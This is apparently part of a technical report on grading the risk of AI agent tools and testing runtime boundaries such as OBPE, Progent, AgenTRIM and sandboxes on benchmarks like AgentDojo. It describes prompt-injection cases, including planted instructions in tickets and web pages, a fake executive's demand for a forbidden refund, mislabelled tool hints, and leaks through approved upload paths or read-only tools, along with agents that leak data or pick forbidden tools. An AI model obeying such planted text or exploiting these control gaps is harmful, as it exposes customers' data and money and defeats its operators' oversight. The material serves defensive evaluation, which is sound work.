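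The guide doesn't define the three levels, so two teams could reasonably disagree about `send_email`. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) defines low, medium and high more firmly. Low covers tools that only read, or that can run repeatedly without further effect, as long as the effects stay within the agent's own working state. Medium covers reversible or limited changes to things the user owns, such as creating a draft or moving a file. High covers anything irreversible, visible to outsiders or able to transfer value, including sending email and sharing files. A borderline tool gets the higher grade, on the grounds that grading too high only adds an authorisation check, while grading too low can expose a capability nobody approved.

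That rule is sensible for a single doubtful tool, but on a large platform the extra checks take a lot of people's time, and a person who faces dozens of trivial approvals a day may stop reading them.

MCP gives servers a way to describe their own tools. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, review the four yes-or-no hints that the protocol introduced in March 2025:

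| Hint | What a "yes" means | Default if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with systems outside its own environment | Yes |

A client that follows the cautious defaults assumes that a tool with no hints may make destructive changes, reach outside systems, and do more damage each time it runs.

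But the server's developer writes the hints and may be the party the client needs protection from, so the Model Context Protocol requires clients not to trust hints from an unknown server. If the retailer's host skipped approval for read-only tools, a hostile server could label `delete_account` read-only and have it run without approval. An honest developer can also add a write operation to an old tool and forget to change the label. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, concludes that a client has to combine the hints with its own local policy. The policy could, for example, let a hint raise a tool's grade but never lower it, since a server has little to gain by exaggerating the danger of its own tools.

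Even accurate hints don't cover data sensitivity, money or privilege, which are three of the six properties. `search_kb` and `read_customer_record` therefore get the same read-only label. A refund overwrites nothing, so a developer could in good faith mark `issue_refund` as non-destructive. Developers have noticed such gaps. Hungerford and colleagues count five separate proposals for new annotations by March 2026, and an interest group at Model Context Protocol later listed six.

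### Adding up a toolset

An organisation with many agents may want one number to rate each agent's whole set of tools. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) addresses financial institutions, which keep an inventory of their models and assign each one a risk tier. It sorts an agent's tools into four weighted classes.

| Class of tool | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only, internal data | 0.5 | Data warehouse queries, internal dashboards |
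| Read-only, external service | 1.0 | Market data feeds |
| Can write, reversible | 2.5 | Drafts, writes to a staging database |
| Can write, irreversible | 5.0 | Trades, credit decisions, wire transfers |

The simplest score adds the weights of all the tools to a measure of what the agent does:

R = (I × A) + Σ wₛnₛ

I is the agent's potential impact from 1 to 10, A is its autonomy from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions), and nₛ is the number of tools in a class with weight wₛ.

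Narayanan and Nagaraj reject this formula because the sum has no limit. An agent with forty read-only tools for internal data gets a tool score of 40 × 0.5 = 20, twice the score of an agent with two tools that make wire transfers (2 × 5.0 = 10).

Their replacement caps the tool sum at 20 and gives it less weight than impact and autonomy:

T = min(Σ wₛnₛ, 20)

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The highest possible score is 38. Agents scoring 28.5 or above are in the top tier, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in the middle, and the rest are in the bottom. Tools can contribute at most 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, so a long list of tools can't lift an agent out of the bottom tier on its own. The paper's test case is a document indexer with sixty read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Its plain sum is 2 + 30 = 32, near the top of the inventory, while its bounded score is 1.2 + 8 = 9.2, which correctly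 leaves it in the bottom tier.

The cap limits the effect of the bad comparison but doesn't correct it. Forty internal queries still contribute 8 points, while two wire-transfer tools contribute only 4. Four wire-transfer tools also reach the cap, so an agent with those four tools and the indexer's impact and autonomy would score the same 9.2 as the indexer. The impact figure should separate the two agents. The owner of the business line assigns that figure, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. If they get it wrong, the mistake won't show up in the tool score.

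A rule without weights handles this case better. It compares agents first by their most dangerous class of tool and counts tools only to break a tie, so an agent with two wire-transfer tools ranks above an agent with any number of query tools.

### OWASP's score for flaws in agents

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation known for its lists of common software security risks, has a more elaborate system called AIVSS, now at version 0.8. It starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to score software flaws from 0 to 10. AIVSS then adds an uplift, called AARS, for the ways an agent can make the same flaw worse:

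AARS = (10 − CVSS_Base) × (Factor_Sum / 10) × ThM

The first bracket is the gap between the flaw's CVSS score and the maximum. Factor_Sum adds the scores of ten features of the agent, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. They include its autonomy, its tools, its memory across sessions, and its ability to take on different identities and to modify itself. ThM, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown a working exploit and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default to 0.97 because many attacks on agents are plain sentences that anyone can reuse.

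The final equation scales the result by the strength of existing protections:

AIVSS = (CVSS_Base + AARS) × Mitigation_Factor

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that somebody has validated.

In one worked example, an attacker types malicious instructions into an internet-facing agent that can write and run code on internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4. Eight of the ten features score 1, and memory and self-modification score 0.5 each, which makes Factor_Sum 9.0. The calculation runs:

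- room left: 10 − 9.4 = 0.6
- AARS: 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.5238
- AIVSS without mitigation: (9.4 + 0.5238) × 1.00 = 9.9238, which rounds to 9.9

Scores of 9.0 and above are "critical". With strong mitigations, the same flaw would score 9.9238 × 0.67, or 6.6, which is "medium". No flaw with strong mitigations can score above 6.7, however bad its consequences would be if the mitigations failed. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier as a provisional value that its designers agreed on and expect to revise once organisations report data.

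AIVSS is a poor fit for rating individual tools. Only one of its ten features concerns them, and it scores 0 for read-only tools, 0.5 for tightly limited ones and 1 for broad, powerful ones. OWASP puts SQL in the last group. If the owner of the agent in the example replaced all its powerful tools with read-only ones, Factor_Sum would fall from 9.0 to 8.0 and the total from 9.92 to 9.87, which still rounds to 9.9. The improvement would show up only if the assessor also recalculated the CVSS score, which contains most of the information about consequences. AIVSS also includes how mature the attack is and how good the defences are, so it measures the urgency of a particular flaw more than the harm a tool could do.

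AIVSS also bunches scores near the top of the scale. Of the first nine worked examples in the document, three are critical under CVSS and seven under AIVSS. All nine assume no mitigation, so a well-defended platform would see more variety, but a team that scores its agents on the default settings may rate nearly everything critical.

### Why grades do not add or multiply

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the step from 5 to 6 doesn't necessarily represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. It advises treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equal. Such scores are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank things without measuring the distance between them. The warning also applies to OWASP's own formula, which adds ten ordinal scores.

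Averaging a tool's grades can make its ranking depend on the numbers chosen for the grades. For example, on a scale from 0 to 3, tool A has 0 for reach and 3 for irreversibility, and tool B has 2 for both. The averages are 1.5 and 2, so B looks worse. If the top grade is written as 5 instead of 3, the grades stay in the same order, but A's average rises to 2.5 and A looks worse.

Real formulas have this weakness. *SkillVetBench* (2026) scores *skills*, packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, with a weighted sum of five grades from 0 to 3:

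SARS = (2·IFR + 1.5·DG + 1.5·AI + 2·BR + 2·CA) / 2.7

IFR measures how easily text can steer the skill off its task, DG how sensitive its data is, AI how irreversible its actions are, BR its blast radius, and CA how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills. A skill that can permanently delete a public dataset on which many organisations rely might get 3 for irreversibility, 3 for blast radius and 0 for the rest, which gives 10.5 / 2.7 = 3.9. A read-only skill with grades of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 gets 11.5 / 2.7 = 4.3. The read-only skill is rated riskier, partly because the score adds IFR, which measures how likely misuse is, to the grades for its consequences.

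Multiplying impact by autonomy has the same problem. In *Recursive Governance*, an impact of 5 means that the agent makes recommendations to a human decision-maker, and an impact of 10 means that it can write directly to something like a trading system without anyone's confirmation. An agent with impact 5 and autonomy 4 scores 20, and so does an agent with impact 10 and autonomy 2, even though the second can place trades unless somebody intervenes in time. The formula also counts the missing confirmation in both impact and autonomy.

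Averaging can hide a single high grade. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's own AI systems into risk tiers, gives the example of a typical tool-using agent whose grades average only 2.08. The agent is still placed in the high-risk tier because two dimensions, the reach of its systems and the paths by which data can leave, score 3. Rating by the worst grade is valid for ordinal data because it requires only that the grades have an order. However, it gives the same rating to a tool that is bad in one respect and a tool that is bad in all of them, so a rater has to compare tied tools directly.

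Some numerical weights are better understood as preferences than as measurements. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* assigns 0, 1 and 4 to tools rated low, medium and high so that software can choose the least risky route to a goal. With those weights, the software chooses a route through three medium tools (3) over a route through one high tool (4). With 0, 1 and 2, it would choose the single high tool. The weights reflect how many medium risks the designers would accept to avoid a high one, which is a reasonable thing for them to decide. An organisation that wants to add up harms needs estimates in a unit that can be added, such as dollars lost or hours of repair work.

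### Grading the call

The ratings described so far give each tool one grade, but the harm a call can do depends heavily on its arguments. For example, the same tool can issue a $5 refund or a $5,000 refund. Younesi therefore grades the tool and its arguments together. His four tiers come from StepGate, a system that decides when a small local model should hand a step to a stronger model.

| Tier | Meaning | Example calls |
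|---|---|---|
| R0 | Read-only | Searching a calendar |
| R1 | Reversible change with little impact | Creating an email draft, adding a private event |
| R2 | Change that outsiders can see, or that affects money or privacy | Emailing an outside recipient, sharing a file externally |
| R3 | Destructive or hard to reverse | Permanently deleting a file, bulk-deleting emails |

A call's tier depends on how reversible its effects are and on its blast radius, so the same function can fall into different tiers. In Younesi's example, a narrow read is R0, but arguments that widen it into a bulk export can raise it to R2 or R3. He set the tier boundaries with explicit rules before running his tests, and he describes the tiers as research annotations that carry no safety guarantee.

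The retailer needs to grade both its tools and the individual calls to them. A tool's grade is based on the worst call its arguments and credential permit, and engineers use it to decide which tools need a boundary. The boundary uses the call's grade, so it can let a small refund through and hold a large one. Grading calls requires software that can interpret the arguments, such as the connectors in OBPE. When the software can't interpret a call, the safe choice is to use the tool's grade.

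A grade for one call misses harm that builds up over several, such as a string of $99 refunds that each pass a $100 limit. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* leaves this problem to future work. *AURA-Eval* has a rule for labelling finished runs. If a harmless-looking read leads to a write that leaks the data, the label goes on the write, but if the read is already the harm, such as listing a directory of secret keys, the label goes on the read. A rater working in advance doesn't know how the run will end, so they have to consider what else the agent could do with the result, and the answer changes whenever the platform adds a tool.

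### Rating by hand

The most direct way to rate a tool is to have someone who knows it grade it against written definitions. This person can find out things that aren't in the tool's description, such as the payment processor's refund limit or the tables a credential can read. Two people's grades will agree more often if the definitions are concrete and the rule for borderline cases is fixed, as in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*.

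Ratings assigned by hand go out of date. A tool's grade can change because a developer edits its code, an administrator widens its credential or someone adds another tool that can send its output elsewhere. The grade should therefore come with a short reason and a record of the credential, so that anyone who makes such a change knows to rate the tool again.

### Rating from names and descriptions

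When there are hundreds of tools, software can do a first pass at rating them. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) used groups of keywords to grade 968 distinct tools from a large set of recorded agent runs from NVIDIA, rating 920 low, 27 medium and 21 high. Low covers searches and lookups, medium covers contained writes such as creating a file, and high covers authentication, messages to outsiders and running commands. The grades were needed to train a detector that predicts from a model's internal state how risky its next action will be.

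About 95% of the tools were rated low, so reviewing the other 48 first would be manageable. These tools come from training data, however, and a company's internal platform could have a very different mix. The keyword method also makes mistakes. It rates `python_exec` high and `run-code` medium, although the names suggest similar capabilities. Financial data lookups are rated low because the ratings depend only on whether a tool changes or sends something, not on how sensitive the data it reads is.

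A language model can rate a tool by reading its whole description instead of matching words. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026), three models independently use each tool's name and description to grade it from L1 to L5, based on scope, reversibility and data sensitivity. L1 is for read-only tools, L3 for access to sensitive data or lasting writes, L4 for irreversible actions or system-level permissions, and L5 for large-scale harm. A tool that looks up customer records would reach L3 on this scale.

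Ratings depend heavily on the model that assigns them. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, gave the same collection of skills to four models. Qwen2.5-32B judged 95% of them vulnerable, Llama-3.1-7B 78%, Llama-3.2-3B 43% and Mixtral-8x7B 35%. On a scale of 0 to 3 for irreversibility, the average grade ranged from 0.47 with Mixtral to 2.01 with the smaller Llama. These are fairly old, small models, and stronger ones may agree more closely. But a retailer that switched from one of these to another would have changed its risk register without changing its tools. Hossain and colleagues recommend combining several judges and using models with at least seven billion parameters. The second recommendation fits their data badly, because Mixtral-8x7B is larger than that and missed the most.

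Models can grade individual calls in the same way. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a rater that receives the tool's name, a shortened version of its arguments and some extracted features, and returns a score from 0 to 1 with a reason. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, the full method missed 3.9% of risky cases but wrongly flagged 36.7% of harmless ones. At that rate, if every flag on the retailer's platform required approval, staff would have to review more than a third of harmless calls. Shortening the arguments is also risky for a tool like `run_sql`, because the dangerous part of a long command could come after the cut.

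All these methods depend on the tool's description being true. The NSA warns that a trusted server can change what a tool does without new approval, so a rating based on last month's description may not apply to the tool's current code.

### Rating from the tool's code

In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University (2026) analyse a tool's code instead of relying on its description. One of their examples is a tool called `write_file`, which is described only as writing some content to a path. Its code also sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service. This may be an unacceptable leak for a company with secret source code, and neither a human nor a model could detect it from the description.

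The analysis examines every path the program could take without running it, and records each point where the program touches the outside world. For `write_file` it produces a short summary, which the paper calls a synopsis:

- the path argument can affect a file write
- the content argument can affect a file write
- the content argument can affect a network write

A rater who had rated the tool as a modest risk because it can change local files would learn from the third line that information can also leave the machine.

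The analysis must assume the worst about values it can't determine in advance. For example, `write_file` might write to the user's project or to a system file, so the analysis alone has to allow for both. Adam and colleagues therefore ask developers to wrap each effect in a small sandbox that receives limits for the particular call, and the analysis checks that every effect is wrapped. The team replayed three recorded sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version. The combination made the right decision in all six cases. Code analysis alone got five right and blocked one legitimate task, while a single fixed sandbox around the whole server got three right. Six cases illustrate the idea but give little evidence of how often it would work elsewhere.

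The more important limit for consequence ratings is that the analysis can't follow a tool's program into other systems, such as shell commands, databases and web services. The synopses for `issue_refund` and `send_email` would show network writes to the payment processor and the mail system, but not that a refund moves money or that an email can't be recalled. The damage from `run_sql` depends on a command that the model writes only when it calls the tool. The prototype also handles only tools written in Rust, while many tool servers use Python or JavaScript, which are harder to analyse reliably.

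Code analysis therefore works best as a check on grades from other sources. If someone graded a tool low on the assumption that it only reads data, but the analysis shows that it also writes data or opens a network connection, the grade needs review.

### The retailer's eight tools

Most of the schemes would underrate `read_customer_record`, the retailer's most obvious privacy risk, because it is read-only. It would be low under Tatsat and Shater's keywords, in the lightest class of *Recursive Governance*, and R0 on a literal reading of Younesi's tiers. Only the L1 to L5 rubric clearly grades the tool by what it returns.

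The ratings below use R0 to R3 with two changes. A read's rating depends on the data it returns, and a message's rating depends on its recipients and content. A tool's worst property determines its rating, and only controls built into the tool count in its favour. The last column shows how far a call's arguments can lower its rating.

| Tool | Grade | Reason | A milder call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_kb` | R0 | Returns articles that are already public | None needed |
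| `read_ticket` | R1 | Returns one customer's message, which may contain personal details | None needed |
| `draft_reply` | R1 | Staff can edit or delete the draft, and nothing leaves the company until they send it | None needed |
| `read_customer_record` | R2 | Returns any customer's address and order history | R1 if the record belongs to the ticket's sender |
| `send_email` | R2 | Can carry whatever the agent has read to any address, and nobody can recall it | R1 if it goes to the customer's own address with only that customer's details |
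| `share_file` | R3 | One file could contain every customer's data, and withdrawing access doesn't retrieve copies | R1 for a product manual |
| `issue_refund` | R3 | Accepts any amount, and recovering a payment depends on the recipient | R2 for a sum no larger than the order's price |
| `run_sql` | R3, highest | Can read, change or delete anything the credential covers | R1 for reading one order's status |

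Most attacks would enter the platform through `read_ticket`, but that doesn't raise this grade because it affects how likely the other tools are to be misused.

`read_customer_record` gets R2 partly because the platform also has `send_email` and `share_file`. Without them, R1 might be enough. Adam and colleagues saw this kind of combination cause a leak when an agent running Claude 4.5 Haiku copied a configuration file containing a secret key into a project, and later published the whole project on request. Each step was ordinary and would not have earned a high grade alone.

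The higher rating for `share_file` than for `send_email` reflects a judgement that its misuse could expose more data. An email can contain only what the agent has read or worked out, which is usually a few records, whereas one call to `share_file` can expose a file with thousands of records that the agent has never opened. Someone who knows that the retailer's shared storage contains only manuals and return labels would rightly rate `share_file` lower, but neither a keyword list nor an analysis of the tool's code would show what the storage contains.

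The rating of `issue_refund` would fall to R2 if the tool itself rejected any amount above the price of the order. This change would take little work and would also prevent the $4,800 mistake caused by confusing cents with dollars.

Three tools share the top grade, so the retailer has to compare them directly. `run_sql` is the worst on nearly every property. It can delete the order history, expose every customer's address at once and, depending on its credential, create new accounts that outlast the incident. Recovery could take days and would depend on the backups. `run_sql` can also undo the protections on other tools. The email rule from the OBPE example compares a recipient with the address on file, and it relies on tickets being unable to change the retailer's records. An agent with `run_sql` could replace a customer's address with an attacker's, and the boundary would then allow the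 email because the two addresses match.

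## Controlled tests of runtime boundaries

Researchers test a runtime boundary by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without it, in a simulated workplace where harmful tool calls do no real damage. The tests measure how often the agent would have done harm without the boundary and how much legitimate work the boundary stops, neither of which can be learned from a proof that the boundary enforces its policy.

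Many of them use AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the chat system Slack. As Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AgenTRIM*, the benchmark has 97 legitimate tasks and 629 variants in which a planted instruction tries to make the agent do something harmful as well. A version for the retailer might ask the agent to summarise the day's tickets, one of which contains a request to email a customer's details to an outsider. Afterwards, ordinary code looks in the simulated mail system for that email and checks separately whether the agent wrote the summary. Over many runs, this gives two measures:

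attack success rate = attacks that reached the attacker's goal / attacks run

benign utility = legitimate tasks completed / legitimate tasks run

Neither the attack success rate nor the share of legitimate tasks completed means much alone, since a boundary that refused every call would score 0% on both. Some researchers also report utility under attack, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finishes while a planted instruction is present.

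The attack success rate depends on how often the model proposes a harmful call and on what the boundary does with it. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested the boundary separately by having a script send 18 forbidden operations to two independently built controllers that enforce the same eight security checks. Both blocked all 18 and completed all 25 legitimate workflows. Because the script always makes the bad request, this test doesn't measure how likely a model is to make it. In live runs without a controller, a DeepSeek model reached the attacker's goal in four of 24 AgentDojo tasks. When the controllers were in place, both blocked every attacker call. However, the permissions in the live runs came from the benchmark's reference solutions, and few real platforms know the correct calls in advance.

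### Prompt rules and shorter tool lists

The retailer could tell its agent in the prompt which tools to avoid, or it could leave those tools off the list that the model reads. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared the two approaches. The test used 507 tools modelled on real services, each assigned to a domain such as payments or analytics. Its 200 tasks pushed an agent from one domain towards a tool in another. In one task, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and pay a $5,000 refund.

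Each model attempted every task under three conditions: with no guidance, with a prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, and behind an MCP proxy that removed the forbidden tools from the tool list. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Rule in the prompt | Filtered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
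| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The prompt rule helped every model, but the models' general ability didn't predict by how much. Claims of authority worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose the forbidden tool in 96% of such tasks without guidance and in 22% with the rule. The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't pick a tool that isn't on its list. The proxy also checks each call against the agent's role, so an agent can't get around it by guessing the name of a hidden tool, which was possible with the Kubernetes server described earlier.

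The first column's rates, 48.5–68.5%, are for models given no guidance. Uppala's abstract, however, gives 48–68% as the rate "even when explicitly instructed not to". Partly because of this wording, others have misquoted the column. Lee and Lee (2026), for example, cite 48.5–68.5% in *Subjects, Not Authors* as the result of prompt-only control.

The test also forced the models to choose a tool, which probably inflated the rates. In a follow-up that let them decline, Uppala gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of these, with either the prompt rule or the filtered list. Llama made no call in only 29%, even with the filtered list. It usually called a permitted tool that couldn't do the job. Filtering therefore keeps a weak model away from the forbidden tools but doesn't stop it from misusing the others.

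On 140 ordinary requests, the proxy never refused a permitted call. Llama completed more of the requests with the filtered list than with the prompt rule (82.1% against 77.9%), but Qwen completed fewer (48.6% against 60.7%), so a shorter list can improve or worsen a model's choice of tools.

Filtering the tool list can only help when a whole tool is off limits. Lee and Lee studied data exchanges between companies, where an agent needs a tool whose results contain fields it must not receive. When the prompt stated the duty to remove those fields, they reached the model in all 105 cases, because a prompt can't change what a tool returns. When the duty was enforced at the tool call, the fields reached the model in none. In separate adversarial trials with live models, data leaked in 56 of 219 runs with the prompt rule and in 54 of 219 with a filtered tool list. Their constraint removes only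 named fields, however, and sensitive values stored elsewhere got through in all seven cases.

For the retailer, filtering is a good way to keep `run_sql` from a support agent, but it does nothing about what `read_customer_record` returns.

### The OBPE benchmark

OBPE, Redpanda's boundary that can narrow calls and remove fields from results, is meant for that second problem. Millstone and colleagues tested it on simulated versions of Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, which handles IT requests. They wrote 71 tasks and used four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. They paired the models with different controls to make 17 conditions and ran each task three times under each condition, for a total of 3,621 trials.

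A trial failed if protected data entered the model's context, if a protected value appeared word for word in the final answer, or if a forbidden change took effect in the backend. Ordinary code detected all three from the logs. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, separately judged whether the agent had done the task and whether it had revealed a protected fact in other words.

The table combines the four models and uses the judgements of Claude Opus 4.8.

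| Share of trials | No rules | Six rules in the prompt | Same rules plus OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Task fulfilled safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

With the prompt rules, protected values nearly disappeared from the agents' answers, but protected data reached the model almost as often as before. An operator who read only the answers would have thought the rules worked very well.

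Compared with prompt rules alone, OBPE cut failures from 57.6% to 0.2%. It also reduced the share of tasks that agents fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%, but "fulfilled" includes tasks completed by breaking the policy. The share fulfilled safely rose from about 22% to about 59% of all tasks. Once the boundary removed the protected part, agents could still do many of the tasks that they had previously done unsafely.

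Some of the lost work was work that the boundary was supposed to stop. The policy called for refusing ten of the 71 tasks and holding two for approval. The judges' instructions counted the requested operation as the work to be done, so a correct refusal scored zero. Agents fulfilled 90.0% of the five tasks that OBPE let through unchanged and 71.7% of the 54 that it narrowed, which accounts for the total:

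(5 × 90.0% + 54 × 71.7% + 12 × 0%) / 71 = 60.9%

Even if agents without OBPE had fulfilled all 12 of the refused and held tasks, those tasks would explain only about 17 of the 18 points lost. OBPE therefore reduced permitted work at least a little, and possibly much more. The benchmark had only five tasks that needed no intervention, too few to show how often OBPE would interfere with ordinary work.

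Safe completion rose from 22.0% to 58.9%, a raw gain of 36.9 points, but Millstone and colleagues' main estimate is 21.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). Many of the 71 tasks are variations on the same scenario, so they grouped the tasks into 35 scenarios and gave each scenario equal weight. Calculated this way, failures fell by 41.2 points (27.7 to 54.9). With GPT-5 as the judge, the gain in safe completion was 19.1 points. The weighted figures are better guides for another platform because a scenario with many variations doesn't dominate them.

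A further comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows why OBPE does more than allow or refuse calls. With only rules that refused calls and limited which records came back, 46.7% of trials were free of failure. Removing protected fields raised this to 69.4%, masking other fields and guarding writes raised it to 88.6%, and masking secrets within the remaining text raised it to 100%.

Millstone and colleagues also tried having a second model review each answer before the user received it. Failures occurred in 58.6% of those trials, about as many as with the prompt rules alone, because the agent had already received the protected data and made the forbidden changes before the review. The reviews required 930 extra model calls.

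The team that wrote the tasks, policies and simulated backends works for the company that runs OBPE in production. The team fixed the tasks and scoring before the main run and published the transcripts, so it probably didn't tune the results afterwards. But a retailer writing its own policy would make mistakes that this benchmark doesn't measure.

### Planted instructions in AgentDojo

Progent and AgenTRIM both address planted instructions more directly. Progent fits its rules to each task. AgenTRIM labels each tool high or low risk in advance. At each step, it exposes only the tools the step needs, and a language model judges every high-risk call.

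Both teams tested on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Progent figures come from Shi and colleagues' revised paper. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) quotes Progent's utility figures.

| Measure | Progent: without → with | AgenTRIM: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 39.9% → 1.0% | 24.3% → 2.3% |
| Benign utility | 79.4% → 76.3% | 71.1% → 77.1% |
| Utility under attack | 54.0% → 61.3% | 60.4% → 69.2% |

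The change within each paper is more informative than any comparison between them. Progent's lower rate (1.0% against 2.3%) does not show that it is the stronger defence, because the two teams' undefended agents already differed by more than 15 points on the same benchmark. Betser and colleagues cite two other papers in which the undefended rates were 17% and 51%. The wording of the attack also matters. In their own tests, the undefended agent followed 3.2% of the weakest kind of planted instruction and 24.3% of the strongest.

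Shi and colleagues obtained their 1.0% under the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the user approves every request to expand the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded, though a reviewer in an experiment has more reason to be careful than a supervisor with a queue of requests. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval. On ASB, a second benchmark with ten scenarios, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

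Most of AgenTRIM's failures came from a single planted instruction telling the agent to visit a certain web page. Visiting a page only reads data, so the tool counted as low risk and the judge never reviewed the call. This instruction succeeded about half the time in 21 Slack tasks, while only three to five of the roughly 600 other attacks succeeded. The rating schemes that put `read_customer_record` in the lowest class have the same problem with read-only tools.

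AgenTRIM probably has higher benign utility because it helps the agent plan. Blocking calls can't by itself help an agent that nobody is attacking, but the system also writes a short summary of progress after each step, and utility fell significantly when Betser and colleagues removed these summaries.

### Scanning calls for signs of danger

Another approach is to look for signs of danger in the calls themselves. The tool in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) scans the arguments of every call for 22 patterns associated with known attacks, such as SQL injection and attempts to read password files. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers compiled from published techniques. It also blocked six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were legitimate database queries that joined two conditions with OR, like the retailer's search for orders that are late or lost.

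The patterns were written to catch the categories that 45 of the 48 attacks fall into, so the perfect score mostly confirms that the patterns work as intended. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of attack may get past the patterns. The 1.2% false alarm rate is more serious than it looks, because one task can involve many calls. If false alarms were spread evenly, a task with ten calls would have a 1 − 0.988¹⁰ = 11% chance of at least one.

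NEXUS reads the agent's whole plan before any call runs, then allows it, blocks it, asks a person to confirm it or sends it back for revision. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, report its accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged plans that really were unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe plans that it flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

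| Test set | Plans | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans generated from the team's own templates | 128 | 0.949 |
| Plans written without matching the wording of the rules | 200 | 0.881 |
| R-Judge, an outside benchmark of agent runs | 564 | 0.861 |
| AgentHarm, an outside benchmark of harmful requests | 352 | 0.591 |

Hossain and colleagues describe the results on their own templates as upper bounds, and the drop on AgentHarm supports this. AgentHarm pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that often use the same tools, and NEXUS received the tools without the user's words. Its F1 was lower than the 0.667 a monitor would get by flagging every request, which would give a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 because half of the requests are harmful.

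NEXUS should have allowed 35 of the 200 harder plans, but it blocked or asked for confirmation on 16 of those 35. At that rate, the retailer's staff would often have to confirm harmless work.

The tests of NEXUS also covered harm that builds up over several calls. When NEXUS checked each turn of a conversation separately, it caught none of 95 dangerous final steps. When it also tracked what the agent had already accessed and attempted, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in 25 legitimate conversations. The team wrote all of these conversations, so the perfect score probably wouldn't carry over to real ones. The difference still supports using boundaries that keep a record of earlier calls.

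### A sandbox and an approved way out

Platforms usually combine several controls because each has gaps. In their November 2026 study, Singh and Srinivasa tested how the controls interact. Some of their agent's tasks required it to upload a report to an approved service, and some of the attacks told it to send a secret to that same service.

The tests used three controls. A guard checked each proposed call, including whether an upload's destination was on the approved list. A sandbox cut off the network and made protected files read-only. Because the sandbox also blocked legitimate uploads, a program outside it could deliver the uploads the guard had approved. The tests consisted of 110 trials on 11 tasks, then 300 trials on 30 tasks, with each task run twice under each arrangement.

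| Arrangement | Harmful runs, 11 tasks | Benign runs completed | Harmful runs, 30 tasks | Benign runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and delivery | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

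The sandbox alone stopped all the harm, but every benign run that needed an upload failed. An approved delivery path outside the sandbox restored all of those uploads but let secrets out again. The path delivered whatever the guard approved, and the guard checked each upload's destination but not its contents. The retailer's recipient rule for `send_email` has the same gap, because it checks who receives an email but not what the email contains.

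Checking the content is harder. A filter that compared outgoing text with known secrets stopped every leak in the smaller set but missed two in the larger one. Singh and Srinivasa then tried a rule that permitted only one fixed public message. It blocked both attacks but also refused both legitimate uploads because of a harmless difference in formatting. A version that tolerated the difference allowed both uploads and still blocked both attacks. A fixed-message rule works for a standard status report, but not for the retailer's free-text emails.

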